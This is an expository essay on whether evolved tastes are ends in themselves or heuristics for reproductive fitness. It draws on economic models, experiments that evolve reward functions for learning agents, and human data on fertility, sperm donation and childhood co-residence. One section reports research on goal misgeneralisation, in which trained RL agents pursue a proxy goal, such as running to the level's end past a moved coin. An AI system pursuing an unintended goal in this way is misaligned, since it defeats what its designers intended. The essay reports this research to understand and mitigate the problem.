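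Assigning values also takes fewer instructions than specifying choices. Specifying which food an animal should choose from every possible pair of 100 foods would take 4,950 instructions (100 × 99 / 2). Giving each food a value takes 100 instructions, plus a way to compare the values.

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, also proves a converse. Any rule that does best whatever the payouts are must choose as if it used this same utility function. This seems to support the heuristics reading, since the function measures food by the offspring it can be expected to produce, though only while food and offspring keep the relationship they had when the pleasure evolved.

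The model also shows only what would be useful, which is weaker evidence than showing what evolved. Vromen (2003), in *Why the economic conception of human behaviour might lack a biological basis*, objects that Robson ignores several relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorising, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Simulations in which reward functions evolve can test part of the argument.

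### Rewards that correct mistaken beliefs

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show that a person who fully understood how the world works would leave more descendants if descendants were all she wanted. She would not need a separate desire for food, because she could work out for herself that eating helps her leave descendants. They then examine what happens when her understanding is imperfect.

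In their model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food she has found. "Success" means surviving long enough to reproduce. It has probability p if she eats and q if she doesn't. She gets a signal about each probability and converts both signals into estimates by the same rule, because selection cannot give her a separate rule for every kind of evidence. Success is worth 1 to her and failure 0. The act of eating is worth y, whatever happens afterwards. She therefore eats whenever

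y + (her estimate of p) − (her estimate of q) > 0

If y is zero, she cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of y makes her indifferent exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good. Zero is the best value only if eating and not eating are, on average, equally good when her two estimates are equal. When her estimates differ, they can be badly wrong without her needing a reward for eating, because a small reward changes her choice only when the choice is close.

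In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but her signal of q is pure noise, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. On average she thinks she has an even chance without the food, when her chance is really one in three. The best reward for eating turns out to be 1/3. Her overall chance of success follows from averaging over all the values of p and the noise:

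| What she wants | What she knows about q | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | Noise | 0.500 |
| Success, plus 1/3 for eating | Noise | 0.525 |
| Success only | The true value | 0.556 |

When she wants only success, for instance, she eats with probability p, so her chance of success is the average of p × p + (1 − p) × 1/3, which is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The reward for eating makes her accept some food she should refuse, but it prevents a larger loss from refusing food she should accept. The reward recovers a little under half of the chance of success she loses through ignorance.

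An improvement from 0.500 to 0.525 is an advantage of about 5 per cent per generation. If one person in a thousand had the taste at first, and children inherited it exactly, more than nine in ten people would have it after 200 generations.

Better calibration of her estimates would not change her choices in the first row. She would still eat whenever the signal for p is higher than the signal for q, under any rule that gives a higher estimate for a higher signal. She needs either knowledge of this particular situation or a reward for eating. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can supply the reward much more easily. Some people like carrots slightly more than others, and selection can act on that difference however complicated the benefits of carrots are. Innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would need many more coordinated changes. They estimate that a fairly complete description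 of basic grammar takes a couple of dozen pages, while current knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands and probably still be less useful than our tastes.

The size of a reward therefore need not match the importance of what it rewards. If people want sex and know that courtship leads to it, courtship needs no reward of its own, however much it matters for reproduction. An act needs a strong reward when people's own information about it is nearly useless. Suppose the true average advantage of an act is a + bt when a person estimates it at t. The best reward is then a/b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the reward is 0.2. If the person's estimates become less informative and b falls to 0.1, the reward rises to 1, as much as reproductive success itself. Samuelson and Swinkels give the examples of blinking and coughing, which people can resist only briefly, presumably because they rarely have a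 good reason to resist.

The same reasoning can explain why people may be bothered by tempting options they refuse. A hunter may know the dangers of today's hunt well but know little about whether he can safely skip a meal, since a famine can follow many years of plenty. Selection then favours a stronger desire for a steak in front of him than for one he would have to hunt for. One way to produce this is to make it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten. He will then feel worse beside a steak he refuses than he would with no steak at all, although the refused steak has no effect on his body. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that such inner conflict can be useful in the environment where it evolved, and is not just the result of having ancient tastes in a modern world where food is plentiful.

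### Heuristics that work as ends

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, divide the information relevant to a choice into two kinds. Some facts stayed the same for so many generations that selection could build them into tastes, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy. Other facts are local, such as where the prey is today, and only the individual can observe them. The paper, a preliminary version, includes a proof that a simple utility function can combine the two. If returns to each action diminish, and better conditions make every action more productive, among other assumptions, the individual will choose the best action given all the information when

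utility = offspring + an extra reward for the action

and the extra reward depends only on the action and the long-standing facts.

Suppose, for example, that eating x portions adds σx − x²/2 units of fitness, so the best number of portions is σ. A woman's own observations suggest that σ is 3, but the long experience of her species, which she cannot consult, would raise the estimate to 5. If she wanted only offspring, she would eat 3 portions. An extra reward of 2 per portion makes her eat 5. The two additional portions lower her fitness from 4.5 to 2.5 by her own estimate, but raise it from 10.5 to 12.5 by the better one.

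She eats food even when she believes it will leave her with fewer descendants, and natural selection favours this behaviour. Food is therefore an end for her by the correction test. But the taste for it spread only because it led to more offspring than following her own judgement would have. It would lose this advantage if she could overrule it whenever she believed that eating would reduce the number of her descendants.

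In these models, food therefore functions as a heuristic, but it is also an end because it appears in the utility function. Rayo and Robson describe such goods as desired for their own sake, unlike money, which people want for what it buys. PhilGoetz counts as values only the outcomes on which selection acts, while the critic counts whatever the mind consults, and both could accept every equation. But the models weaken one argument for the heuristics reading, which is that a sensible person who learned that food is only a means in evolutionary terms would treat it as one too. A taste for food that corrects for her errors is useful partly because she does not treat food as only a means.

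In this version she still wants offspring, among other things, but that depends partly on how we write the function. Rayo and Robson note that the same utility could depend on the action and the state of the world, without listing offspring separately. The utility generally cannot be offspring alone.

### Wanting something and enjoying it

In the models so far, a person's pleasure in an outcome is also her reason for choosing it. Psychologists distinguish the two, calling the value that guides a choice "decision utility" and the satisfaction that follows "experienced utility". Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, explain why they might differ. For example, people who imagine moving to California expect to be much happier there, but Schkade and Kahneman found that Californians are no happier than other people.

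In this explanation, pleasure has a minimum and a maximum strength because it depends on physical processes in the brain, and people can confuse two options that would please them almost equally. If someone can distinguish 100 levels of pleasure and her fitness could end up anywhere from 0 to 1,000, each level covers 10 units, and she may miss a difference of 5. If an earlier choice has narrowed the possibilities to between 400 and 500, spreading the 100 levels over that range lets her notice a difference of 1. Selection therefore favours pleasures that readjust to a person's circumstances.

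If she foresaw this readjustment when making the earlier choice, she would expect to feel much the same whichever way she chose, and would have little reason to choose well. Robson and Samuelson model two choices in a row, where the first affects which second choice is best. They show that the utility guiding the first choice will generally differ from the satisfaction she later feels. She is wrong about how happy the move to California will make her, and this error helps her make choices that increase her fitness.

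In the model, her utility depends on total fitness, so even someone rewarded only for fitness would misjudge her future happiness in this way. This misjudgment is therefore not evidence for either reading, but it does make it harder to tell what a person ultimately wants. Someone who works for years towards a promotion and then feels little satisfaction may still have wanted the promotion.

### Preferences that other people can see

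An individual's reproductive success also depends on what other people do, and they may act differently if they know what she wants. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) survey models of this situation and ask when selection favours material self-interest, meaning a desire only for one's own material payoff. The models usually treat this payoff as a measure of evolutionary success.

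Most of these models start with a population in which everyone has the same utility function and add a few people with a different one. Each person chooses what is best by her own utility function, given what the others do. The original function is evolutionarily stable if its holders earn a higher average payoff than the newcomers whenever the newcomers are rare enough. When each person's payoff depends only on her own choice and she perceives the situation correctly, self-interest is stable, and preferences that lead to different behaviour are not. Alger and Weibull report that in social interactions, selection favours self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If people know one another's preferences, self-interest is unstable in virtually all games.

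A game of dividing ten coins shows why. One player proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A coin toss decides who proposes. Self-interested people accept a single coin, so proposers offer one and keep nine, and each person averages (9 + 1)/2 = 5. A rare person might care enough about fairness to refuse anything below four, while still offering others only one coin when she proposes. If others can see that she would refuse a low offer, they offer her four, and she averages (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. If they cannot see it, they offer her one, she refuses, and she averages (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5.

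Her concern for fairness benefits her only because she really would refuse an unfair offer. If she dropped it whenever it stopped benefiting her, she would accept one coin once it was offered, and a proposer who knew this would offer one. In this case, selection can favour valuing fairness regardless of its payoff, and a flexible rule for increasing the payoff would do worse. This supports the ends reading more strongly than the taste for food does, because it does not depend on any ignorance about the world. But it does require that other people can recognise her preferences, and people can pretend to be less willing to compromise than they are. Alger and Weibull concentrate on the two extremes, where everyone knows everyone else's preferences or nobody does, while real people usually have partial information.

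Self-interest also does badly when people with a rare preference meet each other more often than by chance, as may happen when children settle near their parents. Selection then favours a mixture of self-interest and what Alger and Weibull call a Kantian concern, roughly a wish to act as one would want others in the same position to act. People with this concern cooperate when they meet, and because they tend to meet each other, they get part of the benefit.

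### Could an organism estimate its own fitness?

In *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, J. H. van Hateren (2015) proposes that organisms internally estimate their own fitness, which he defines as the rate at which an organism can be expected to reproduce. This rate falls in a famine and can recover afterwards. He suggests that the estimate is spread through the organism's physiology and is not necessarily conscious. On his account, a high estimate is the organism's overall goal, and its other goals are sub-goals that should contribute to it on average. If this is right, fitness would be the organism's own objective as well as the criterion that selected it, which would support the heuristics reading more strongly than a history in which fitness shaped people's tastes.

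In the proposed mechanism, the organism changes its behaviour little when the estimate is high and more when it is low. A person looking for a warm place in a dark room could similarly shuffle about when she is cold and stand still when she is warm. She would end up spending most of her time in the warmer places, even without a map of the room.

Van Hateren supports the idea with computer simulations. He represents the environment by one changing number and each organism by two others, one for its heredity and one for its behaviour, which can change faster. The organism's two numbers add up to its phenotype, the form in which it meets the environment, and the closer this sum is to the environment's number, the higher the organism's fitness. In earlier simulations, populations that varied more when fitness was low outcompeted populations with a fixed amount of variation.

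The 2015 simulations add cooperation. In all 100 runs, populations whose members helped others with a similar phenotype outcompeted populations whose members helped only those with the same heredity. He offers this as a reason people cooperate with non-relatives who resemble them. The result depends on his assumption that help is worth more in larger groups, because groups with a shared phenotype were typically larger than groups with shared heredity.

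These simulations show that an estimate of fitness would be useful to an organism that had one, but not that any brain has one. They also leave out much of the difficulty by using a single dimension, since an organism that only has to match one number never has to weigh food against friendship. Van Hateren acknowledges that keeping sub-goals in line with the overall goal is a highly complex topic and leaves it outside the scope of the article, but it is most of what the heuristics reading needs to explain.

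The organism would also have to base the estimate on things it can detect, such as nutrients, threats and its own bodily state. For the reason Robson gives, it cannot learn from its own offspring how much weight to give each of these, so selection would have to set most of the weights over many generations. An estimate with fixed weights for food, safety and social standing leads to the same choices as a utility function that rewards those three things. The proposal would differ from the other models only if the weights changed during a person's life when one of these things stopped predicting reproduction. For example, sex with contraception would then become less appealing to people who understood how contraception works.

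Van Hateren notes that a high estimate would work as a goal no matter what it represented, and that only selection keeps the estimate close to true fitness. If the environment changed faster than selection could adjust the estimate, the organism would keep pursuing a high estimate even when this lowered its fitness.

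## Computer experiments that evolve reward functions

The economic models prove that a reward for something besides offspring can be useful to an animal that lacks certain knowledge. They are less informative about how this applies to an agent that has to learn everything by trial and error, or which rewards would be most useful to it. Computer experiments can investigate both questions. An experimenter chooses a simple measure of fitness, such as the number of meals eaten, and gives copies of one learning program different reward functions. The best reward function is the one whose copy ends its life with the highest fitness.

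### The best reward for a particular learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this idea exact. An agent that learns from the reward function r in some environment produces a history h, which records everything it observed and did. A fitness function F gives each history a number. The optimal reward function is then

r* = the r with the highest average F(h)

where the average covers all the environments in which the agent might find itself, and all the accidents of its life there. The agent never sees F. It learns only from r, much as an animal learns from pleasure and pain without any count of its descendants.

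One candidate for the reward function r rewards the agent for each unit of fitness as it occurs. The best candidate must therefore do at least as well as fitness itself, and the experiments test whether any does better.

The agents use a standard method called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step, it revises the estimate for the action it has just taken:

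new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + 0.99 × best estimate in the next situation)

The number α sets how fast the agent learns. With enough experience, the estimates approach the values in Bellman's equation. Throughout the agent's life, the method uses the reward function to correct the estimates, but nothing corrects the reward function itself during that time.

### An agent that values water

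In the first experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these corners vary between environments. Fitness rises by one for each step the agent is not hungry, and a meal relieves hunger for only one step. Drinking does not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns about ten steps after a drink.

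Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. With many of them, agents ate more meals over a life of 75,000 steps than with any reward that depended on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, which amounts to a small penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every other reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalized thirst. But when the penalty was too large, agents drank so often that they did not eat enough.

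The penalty helps because it is immediate. An agent rewarded only for eating has to discover that drinking now lets it eat many steps later, on the far side of a wall. Drinking makes eating possible in every environment, so the search can build that rule into the reward, but the location of the water varies, so each agent has to learn it.

The best reward also gave 1.0 for being thirsty just after a meal and only 0.5 for being neither hungry nor thirsty. The agent is hardly ever in either state, so this apparent preference for thirst probably had little effect on fitness. The search would therefore have favored more sensible values only weakly. Selection could leave similar oddities in animals' tastes where those tastes rarely affected how many young they had.

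### Playing with empty boxes

The second experiment replaces food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains prey. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat on the next step before the prey escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a life of 20,000, so no behaviour in the first half can raise fitness directly. The search covered 54,000 reward functions. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an extension of the first paper, give the winners for this version:

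| Situation | Best reward overall | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward function overall penalizes a hungry agent less for a half-open box than for anything else around it. The agent therefore spends the first half of its life running between empty boxes and opening them. When the prey arrives, the agent has already learned this routine and eats at a nearly constant rate from the start. The agent rewarded only for eating starts learning only then. Even later, it mostly waits beside one box for the lid to close, which takes ten steps on average, although walking to the other box is usually quicker.

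The small negative rewards for hunger also push the agent to explore. All the estimates in the table start near zero. If the agent gets a reward of −0.01 for each step it is hungry, any action it has tried soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't, so it tries the others. A reward of zero for hunger doesn't have this effect, and agents with that reward did far worse. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best for an agent of this kind that lives indefinitely, but it can change how quickly the agent finds that behaviour.

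The agent's interest in boxes resembles curiosity in animals. Psychologists such as Clark Hull once tried to explain curiosity as a learned means, arguing that exploring becomes attractive because it has led to food or safety. Singh and colleagues review the evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the connection. A signal that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal when food stops following it, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal without any such pairing. This is close to a correction test on animals, and curiosity does not behave like a means to food.

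The box-opening agent gives the same result, since it keeps opening boxes even after 10,000 steps without a meal. This supports only limited conclusions, because the agent cannot represent fitness or learn that boxes are "for" food, so it cannot correct itself. The experimenters also allowed reward functions to refer only to hunger and the state of the boxes. Within those limits, the experiment shows that selecting for a single quantity can produce an agent that is rewarded for several things.

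### Why limits on the agent matter

The largest effect comes from another experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which the agent has a flawed model of its world. The agent is a bird that searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can see only when it reaches it. Each time the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird plans carefully, using a model built from its own experience, but the model cannot record that the bird has just looked in a corridor and found nothing. So the bird keeps expecting food where it has found food before.

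A bird rewarded only for eating gets stuck and eats about 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps, while a bird that moves at random eats 60.5. The best reward function found adds a bonus of 1 − 1/c for an action that the bird last took in the same place c steps ago, so the bonus is 0 for an immediate repetition and 0.9 after ten steps. The bonus has a weight of 0.989, and eating has a weight of only 0.147. A bird with this reward function eats 408.7 worms on average, even though the reward for trying something it has not done lately can be more than six times the reward for eating a worm.

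Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, explains when such additions are worthwhile. He compares an agent that has limits, such as a short memory or a poor model, with the best possible agent given unlimited memory and computing time. The unlimited agent needs only the designer's measure of success as its reward, because it already does as well as possible by that measure. A limited agent does worse, but a different reward can make up part of the difference. In Sorg's longer runs of the same experiment, the bird with the best reward ate 75 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 115 for a bird that kept track of where it had already looked.

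Sorg also varied one limit at a time, letting the bird see the worm but restricting how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst position, it had to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. A bird that could look that far did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating, while one that looked zero steps ahead moved at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the bonus for novelty helped, at some depths as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

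Agents with different limits do best with different rewards. In one of Sorg's environments, the agent cannot tell apart the two squares of a dark room. It expects to walk in on one side and sometimes come out on the other, so it keeps going in and out of the same door. The best reward includes a heavy penalty for being in places where the agent's predictions keep failing, which Sorg compares to anxiety. With this reward, the agent learns to walk around the room, and its intake rises from 14 to 90 worms per 1,000 steps. The same reward and weights also worked well in a second, windy environment. The agent ate 78 worms per 1,000 steps there, compared with 81 using weights chosen for that environment and 34 using a reward based only on eating.

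The fitness measure in these experiments depends only on worms. The novelty bonus and the penalty for bad predictions come from weaknesses in the agent's planning and memory. If animals are similar, some of a species' values may depend as much on the peculiarities of its brain as on its environment, and nobody could deduce those values from fitness alone.

The best reward function also depends on how long the agent lives. In another of Sorg's environments, a fish is worth 25 times as much as a worm, but catching fish is harder to learn because the agent has to carry a worm to the water as bait without eating it. For lives of up to 25,000 steps, the agent with the best reward function gets almost all its success from eating worms. At 26,000 steps, a different reward function is best, and the agent gets almost all its success from fish.

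### What follows for an agent without limits

Sorg's result seems to favour the view that complex values are heuristics. If rewards for novelty or water exist only to compensate for poor planning, they are substitutes for fitness, and a perfect planner could do without them. The economic models imply the same for a person who fully understands the world.

But the result compares designs, so it doesn't predict what an existing agent will do when its limits disappear. If the worm-hunting bird were given a perfect memory but kept its reward function, it would still receive up to 0.989 for a novel action and 0.147 for a worm, and it could plan for novelty more effectively. It might eat fewer worms than a bird with the same memory and a simpler reward. Making it want only worms would require changing its reward function, and in nature only further selection changes innate rewards.

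Further selection might still not leave a single goal. A reward can contain extra terms that cancel out over a lifetime, as when the chess player enjoys capturing pieces but later loses an equal amount of enjoyment. An unlimited planner behaves the same with or without such terms, so selection would not remove them. It would remove only extra rewards that reduce the planner's fitness.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a reward for eating and a reward for play differ only in degree. Sex is more closely related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but they see both as only predictors of that success. On this view, fitness is no more the real goal behind play than behind sex or hunger, and a defender of the ends reading can accept the framework. A defender of the heuristics reading can also accept it, by calling all these rewards predictors.

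### Giving agents fitness as their reward

Researchers can also skip the search for a reward function and reward agents directly for spreading their genes. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) did this in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated world where agents gather food, attack one another and reproduce. At each step, a living agent's reward is a count of all living agents, including itself, with each weighted by the fraction of genes it shares with the agent. If the only others alive are a relative who shares half its genes and a stranger who shares a quarter, the agent receives 1 (for itself) + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less.

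In the simpler of two worlds, where offspring were exact copies of their parent, the agents' behaviour went through several stages without separate rewards for food, kindness or sacrifice. They first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. As they got better at gathering food, they began to reproduce, and violence within families increased because relatives met more often. They then learned to spare their kin. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food.

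This demonstrates that the heuristics reading is possible, since a one-line reward produced behavior that we might call family loyalty in people. But the agents had advantages that no animal has. The simulation counted gene copies for them and gave them their exact relatedness to each agent they could see. Their policies also carried over through many training episodes, so they learned from far more births and deaths than anyone observes in one lifetime. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is possible only in a simulation. The run that showed these stages also used a version of the reward that gave more frequent feedback.

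Their agents did better than agents trained by a standard evolutionary method, which scores whole lives and ignores the individual decisions within them. When the best families from each method shared a world, those from the evolutionary method quickly died out. These tests compared training methods, rather than a reward for fitness with a reward found by search, so they don't contradict the experiments with water and boxes.

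### Reward functions written as programs

Trying every reward function becomes impractical as their number grows. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming, a search that repeatedly varies and selects among computer programs, to find rewards for the hungry-thirsty world. The evolved programs did better than the best of the 3,240 rewards, partly because they could use any number rather than only those in a fixed set. Giving the programs up to four random numbers as extra inputs slowed progress only a little, which suggests that the search favored programs that ignored them. These were early results from one small environment.

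A much newer system also removes the fixed measure of fitness. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use language models to write reward functions as short programs, train a separate policy on each, and score every policy under every reward function. A reward function survives if the policy trained on it outscores all the other policies and random behaviour under that function. The language models write new reward functions by modifying the survivors.

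In a simulation of a running animal, one reward led to a coordinated backward gallop, another to a low crawl and another to jumping on the spot. Bolouri and colleagues score each policy on all the rewards and measure how much the patterns of scores differ, where 0 means that every policy has the same pattern of strengths. Over four environments, the final populations averaged 0.38, compared with 0.22 without the language model that plans what to try next and 0.16 when the system created each new reward without regard to the existing ones.

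This variety is weak evidence about natural selection, since the planning model is given the diversity scores and uses them to choose new rewards. An accidental result in a card game is more informative. A policy trained on one arithmetic reward scored higher on several other rewards than the policies trained on them, and those rewards died out. As with water and worms, training an agent directly on a goal was not always the best way to achieve it.

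Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object to treating success and reward each as a single number to maximise, as most of these experiments do. They argue that natural selection has no such fixed objective, since organisms only have to survive and reproduce well enough in their own niches. They also argue that an animal's drives work more like limits to respect than quantities to add up.

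For example, suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death at or below 5 per cent. Hunting in the open brings 10 units of food at a risk of 8 per cent, and hunting in the woods brings 4 units at 2 per cent, so the animal has to choose the woods. Now suppose it hunts on only a random half of days and stays safely at home on the rest. The open then brings an average of 5 units at 4 per cent and the woods 2 units at 1 per cent, so the animal should choose the open. No single score for each option, averaged over the days, can produce both choices, because halving two scores never changes which is higher.

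This counts against the idea that one simple reward always underlies an animal's goals, but the argument is conceptual, and Hamidi and Deacon report no experiment. They also accept that having several drives is not enough to refute that idea, since a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number. The best reward in the hungry-thirsty world is such a formula, and the agent behaves the same whether we count it as one goal or two.

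### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In all these experiments, the experimenter wrote down the reward and so knows what it is, but a trained policy can come to pursue something else. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with a reward for getting the coin, then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Retaining a skill but using it to pursue the wrong goal is called goal misgeneralisation.

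Another of their experiments is closer to the question of means and ends. An agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and keys were useful only as a means to open them. It trained in levels where keys were scarce, so collecting every key made sense. In levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

The cause differs from that in the box experiments, where the search selected a reward for opening boxes because that reward improved fitness. In CoinRun, the reward was always for getting the coin, but during training "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour, so either goal would have earned the same reward. Human tastes could have either history. A liking for sweetness may be an innate reward that selection favoured, while a miser's love of money looks more like the agent's pursuit of keys.

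*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) showed that including a few levels that separate the two goals may not teach an agent the intended one if training only maximises the average reward. If the coin is away from the end in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, and imperfect training may never remove such a small loss. Training methods that seek out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward were more robust, but they still sometimes failed. Natural selection also works on averages, so it may be slow to correct a taste that only rarely reduces fitness.

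Behaviour alone doesn't establish that the CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the end of the level. Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of a similar agent, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. They found that it pursued several goals depending on the situation, including the cheese and the corner. Eleven of the network's internal channels tracked the position of the cheese, and the researchers could partly control where the agent went by changing them.

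This is better evidence about what the agent tracks than its route through a maze, but it still doesn't show whether the corner is an end for the agent. The correction test requires telling the agent that the cheese has moved away from the corner for good, which nobody can do. Researchers can only train it further, and that may change the goal they were trying to identify.

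## What human behaviour shows about fitness as a goal

People can learn that the consequences of their behaviour have changed, unlike a maze-solving network, which can't be told that the cheese has moved for good. Most adults now know that contraception prevents pregnancy, and that an adopted brother is usually no more closely related to them than a stranger. This knowledge should change people's behaviour much more if they want to spread their genes than if they want sex, company and family for their own sake.

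### Contraception and small families

Couples who use contraception still want sex, even though they know it will probably not lead to a child. By the correction test, they want it at least partly for its own sake. For most of human history, a desire for sex and a desire for descendants would have led to similar behaviour, just as "go right" and "get the coin" did while the CoinRun agents were training. With contraception, the two desires can lead to different behaviour, and people have continued to pursue sex.

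But people who want descendants might also use contraception, to time births so that more of their children do well. The number of children they end up with is better evidence than whether they use contraception. Demographers measure this with the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her childbearing years. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace its population.

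The world's fertility rate fell from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. *Did you know?*, on the demography site N-IUSSP, counts 131 of 237 countries and areas below the replacement level of 2.1, with 68 per cent of the world's people. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity probably fell below replacement in 2026, as bne IntelliNews reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Under the UN's central projection, this is about two decades away.

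South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, then the lowest in the world, and recovered to 0.8 in 2025, with 0.63 in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Births up 13% in Aug. to highest in 7 years* (2026) reports the 26th monthly increase in births in a row. But if the rate stayed at 0.8, each generation would be about 38 per cent as large as the one before (0.8 / 2.1), and the grandchildren's generation would be about 15 per cent as large as their grandparents'.

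Much of the shortfall in South Korean births below replacement level is probably unwanted. In a 2024 government survey, the average ideal number of children was 1.89, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*, which also mentions soaring house prices. But even that ideal is below replacement. Someone who wanted to spread her genes would want as many children as she could successfully raise, even if that meant more than two.

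People who choose to have no children are even further from maximising fitness, unless they help their relatives enough to make up for it. A woman would have to help her sister raise two extra children for each child she gives up having. Some childless people do a lot for their nieces and nephews, but few seem to stay childless in order to do so.

A biologist might reply that small families can be a good long-term strategy, because an only child gets more education and property. To give their parents as many grandchildren as three siblings would, an only child would need three times as many children as each sibling would have had. That could happen where many children die young or cannot afford to marry. It is much less likely where nearly all children survive and most have small families themselves.

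Many people who have few children save for retirement and choose schools years in advance, so poor planning does not easily explain why they don't have more. If their underlying goal were to leave descendants, they would have to plan flexibly for almost everything except that goal. Government policies to make children more affordable raise low fertility only slightly, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). This is weaker evidence about what people want, because the payments may cover only a small part of what a child costs.

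### Donating sperm and eggs

Donating sperm is an excellent way for a man to spread his genes, because other people pay to raise the children. Men who had that goal would compete to donate and offer sperm banks money. In the United States, the banks pay the donors instead, and most men never apply. Some would fail the screening, and others worry about a child contacting them later. Many have probably never considered donating, but this also suggests that they don't have the goal, because people tend to look for ways to get what they want.

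Egg donation is a less useful test. It requires hormone injections and a minor operation, so even a woman who wanted more descendants might reasonably refuse.

People still care about children. Some go through years of fertility treatment, and others adopt. Adoption gives them a child to love and bring up, but usually no additional copies of their genes. These parents seem to want mainly a family, which for most of human history was also how people passed on their genes.

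### People who grow up together

Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant, so selection should favour avoiding sex with siblings. In 1891, the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people develop a sexual aversion to anyone they live closely with from early childhood. This simple rule wouldn't require any knowledge of genetics, but it would also create an unnecessary aversion between unrelated people who grew up together. Researchers have studied several groups in which unrelated children were raised this way.

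*Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) reviews the best-known cases. In northern Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl and raised her to marry their son. Arthur Wolf compared these "minor" marriages with ordinary arranged marriages, in which the couple first met on their wedding day. Among more than 14,000 marriages, the ordinary ones produced 25 per cent more children, and the minor ones were 2.5 times as likely to end in divorce. The effects were strongest when the girl had joined the family before she was three. Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village, where marriages between cousins who had often grown up together produced 23 per cent fewer children than other marriages.

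In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children of the same age used to live together in a communal house. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people from these communities and found only 14 between members of the same peer group, or about 0.5 per cent. He had expected about 4 per cent in small groups. None of the 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together.

These results fit Westermarck's rule, but they have other possible explanations. The adopted girls in Taiwan were often treated harshly, and other people looked down on minor marriages. These couples still had more than four children on average, so they felt less attraction at most, not aversion. Marriage records also measure desire only indirectly. John Hartung reanalysed the kibbutz data and found roughly as many marriages within peer groups as would be expected given the other partners available.

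Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal houses. More than half remembered a moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, and only two reported aversion. Many had avoided acting on the attraction because a romance could have disrupted the group they had to keep living with. The interviewees were recalling feelings from years earlier. The study also did not measure how attractive they had found people outside the group, so they could have been attracted to their peers but less than to other people.

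Lieberman and Lobel later surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim. On a scale from −10 for strong aversion to 10 for strong attraction, men's average ratings of female peers were −2.05 in one sample and −1.39 in another. Men were less attracted to peers they had lived with longer, as Westermarck would predict, but women were more attracted to those peers. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, points out that a slightly negative average could include strong attraction to one peer and none to the others.

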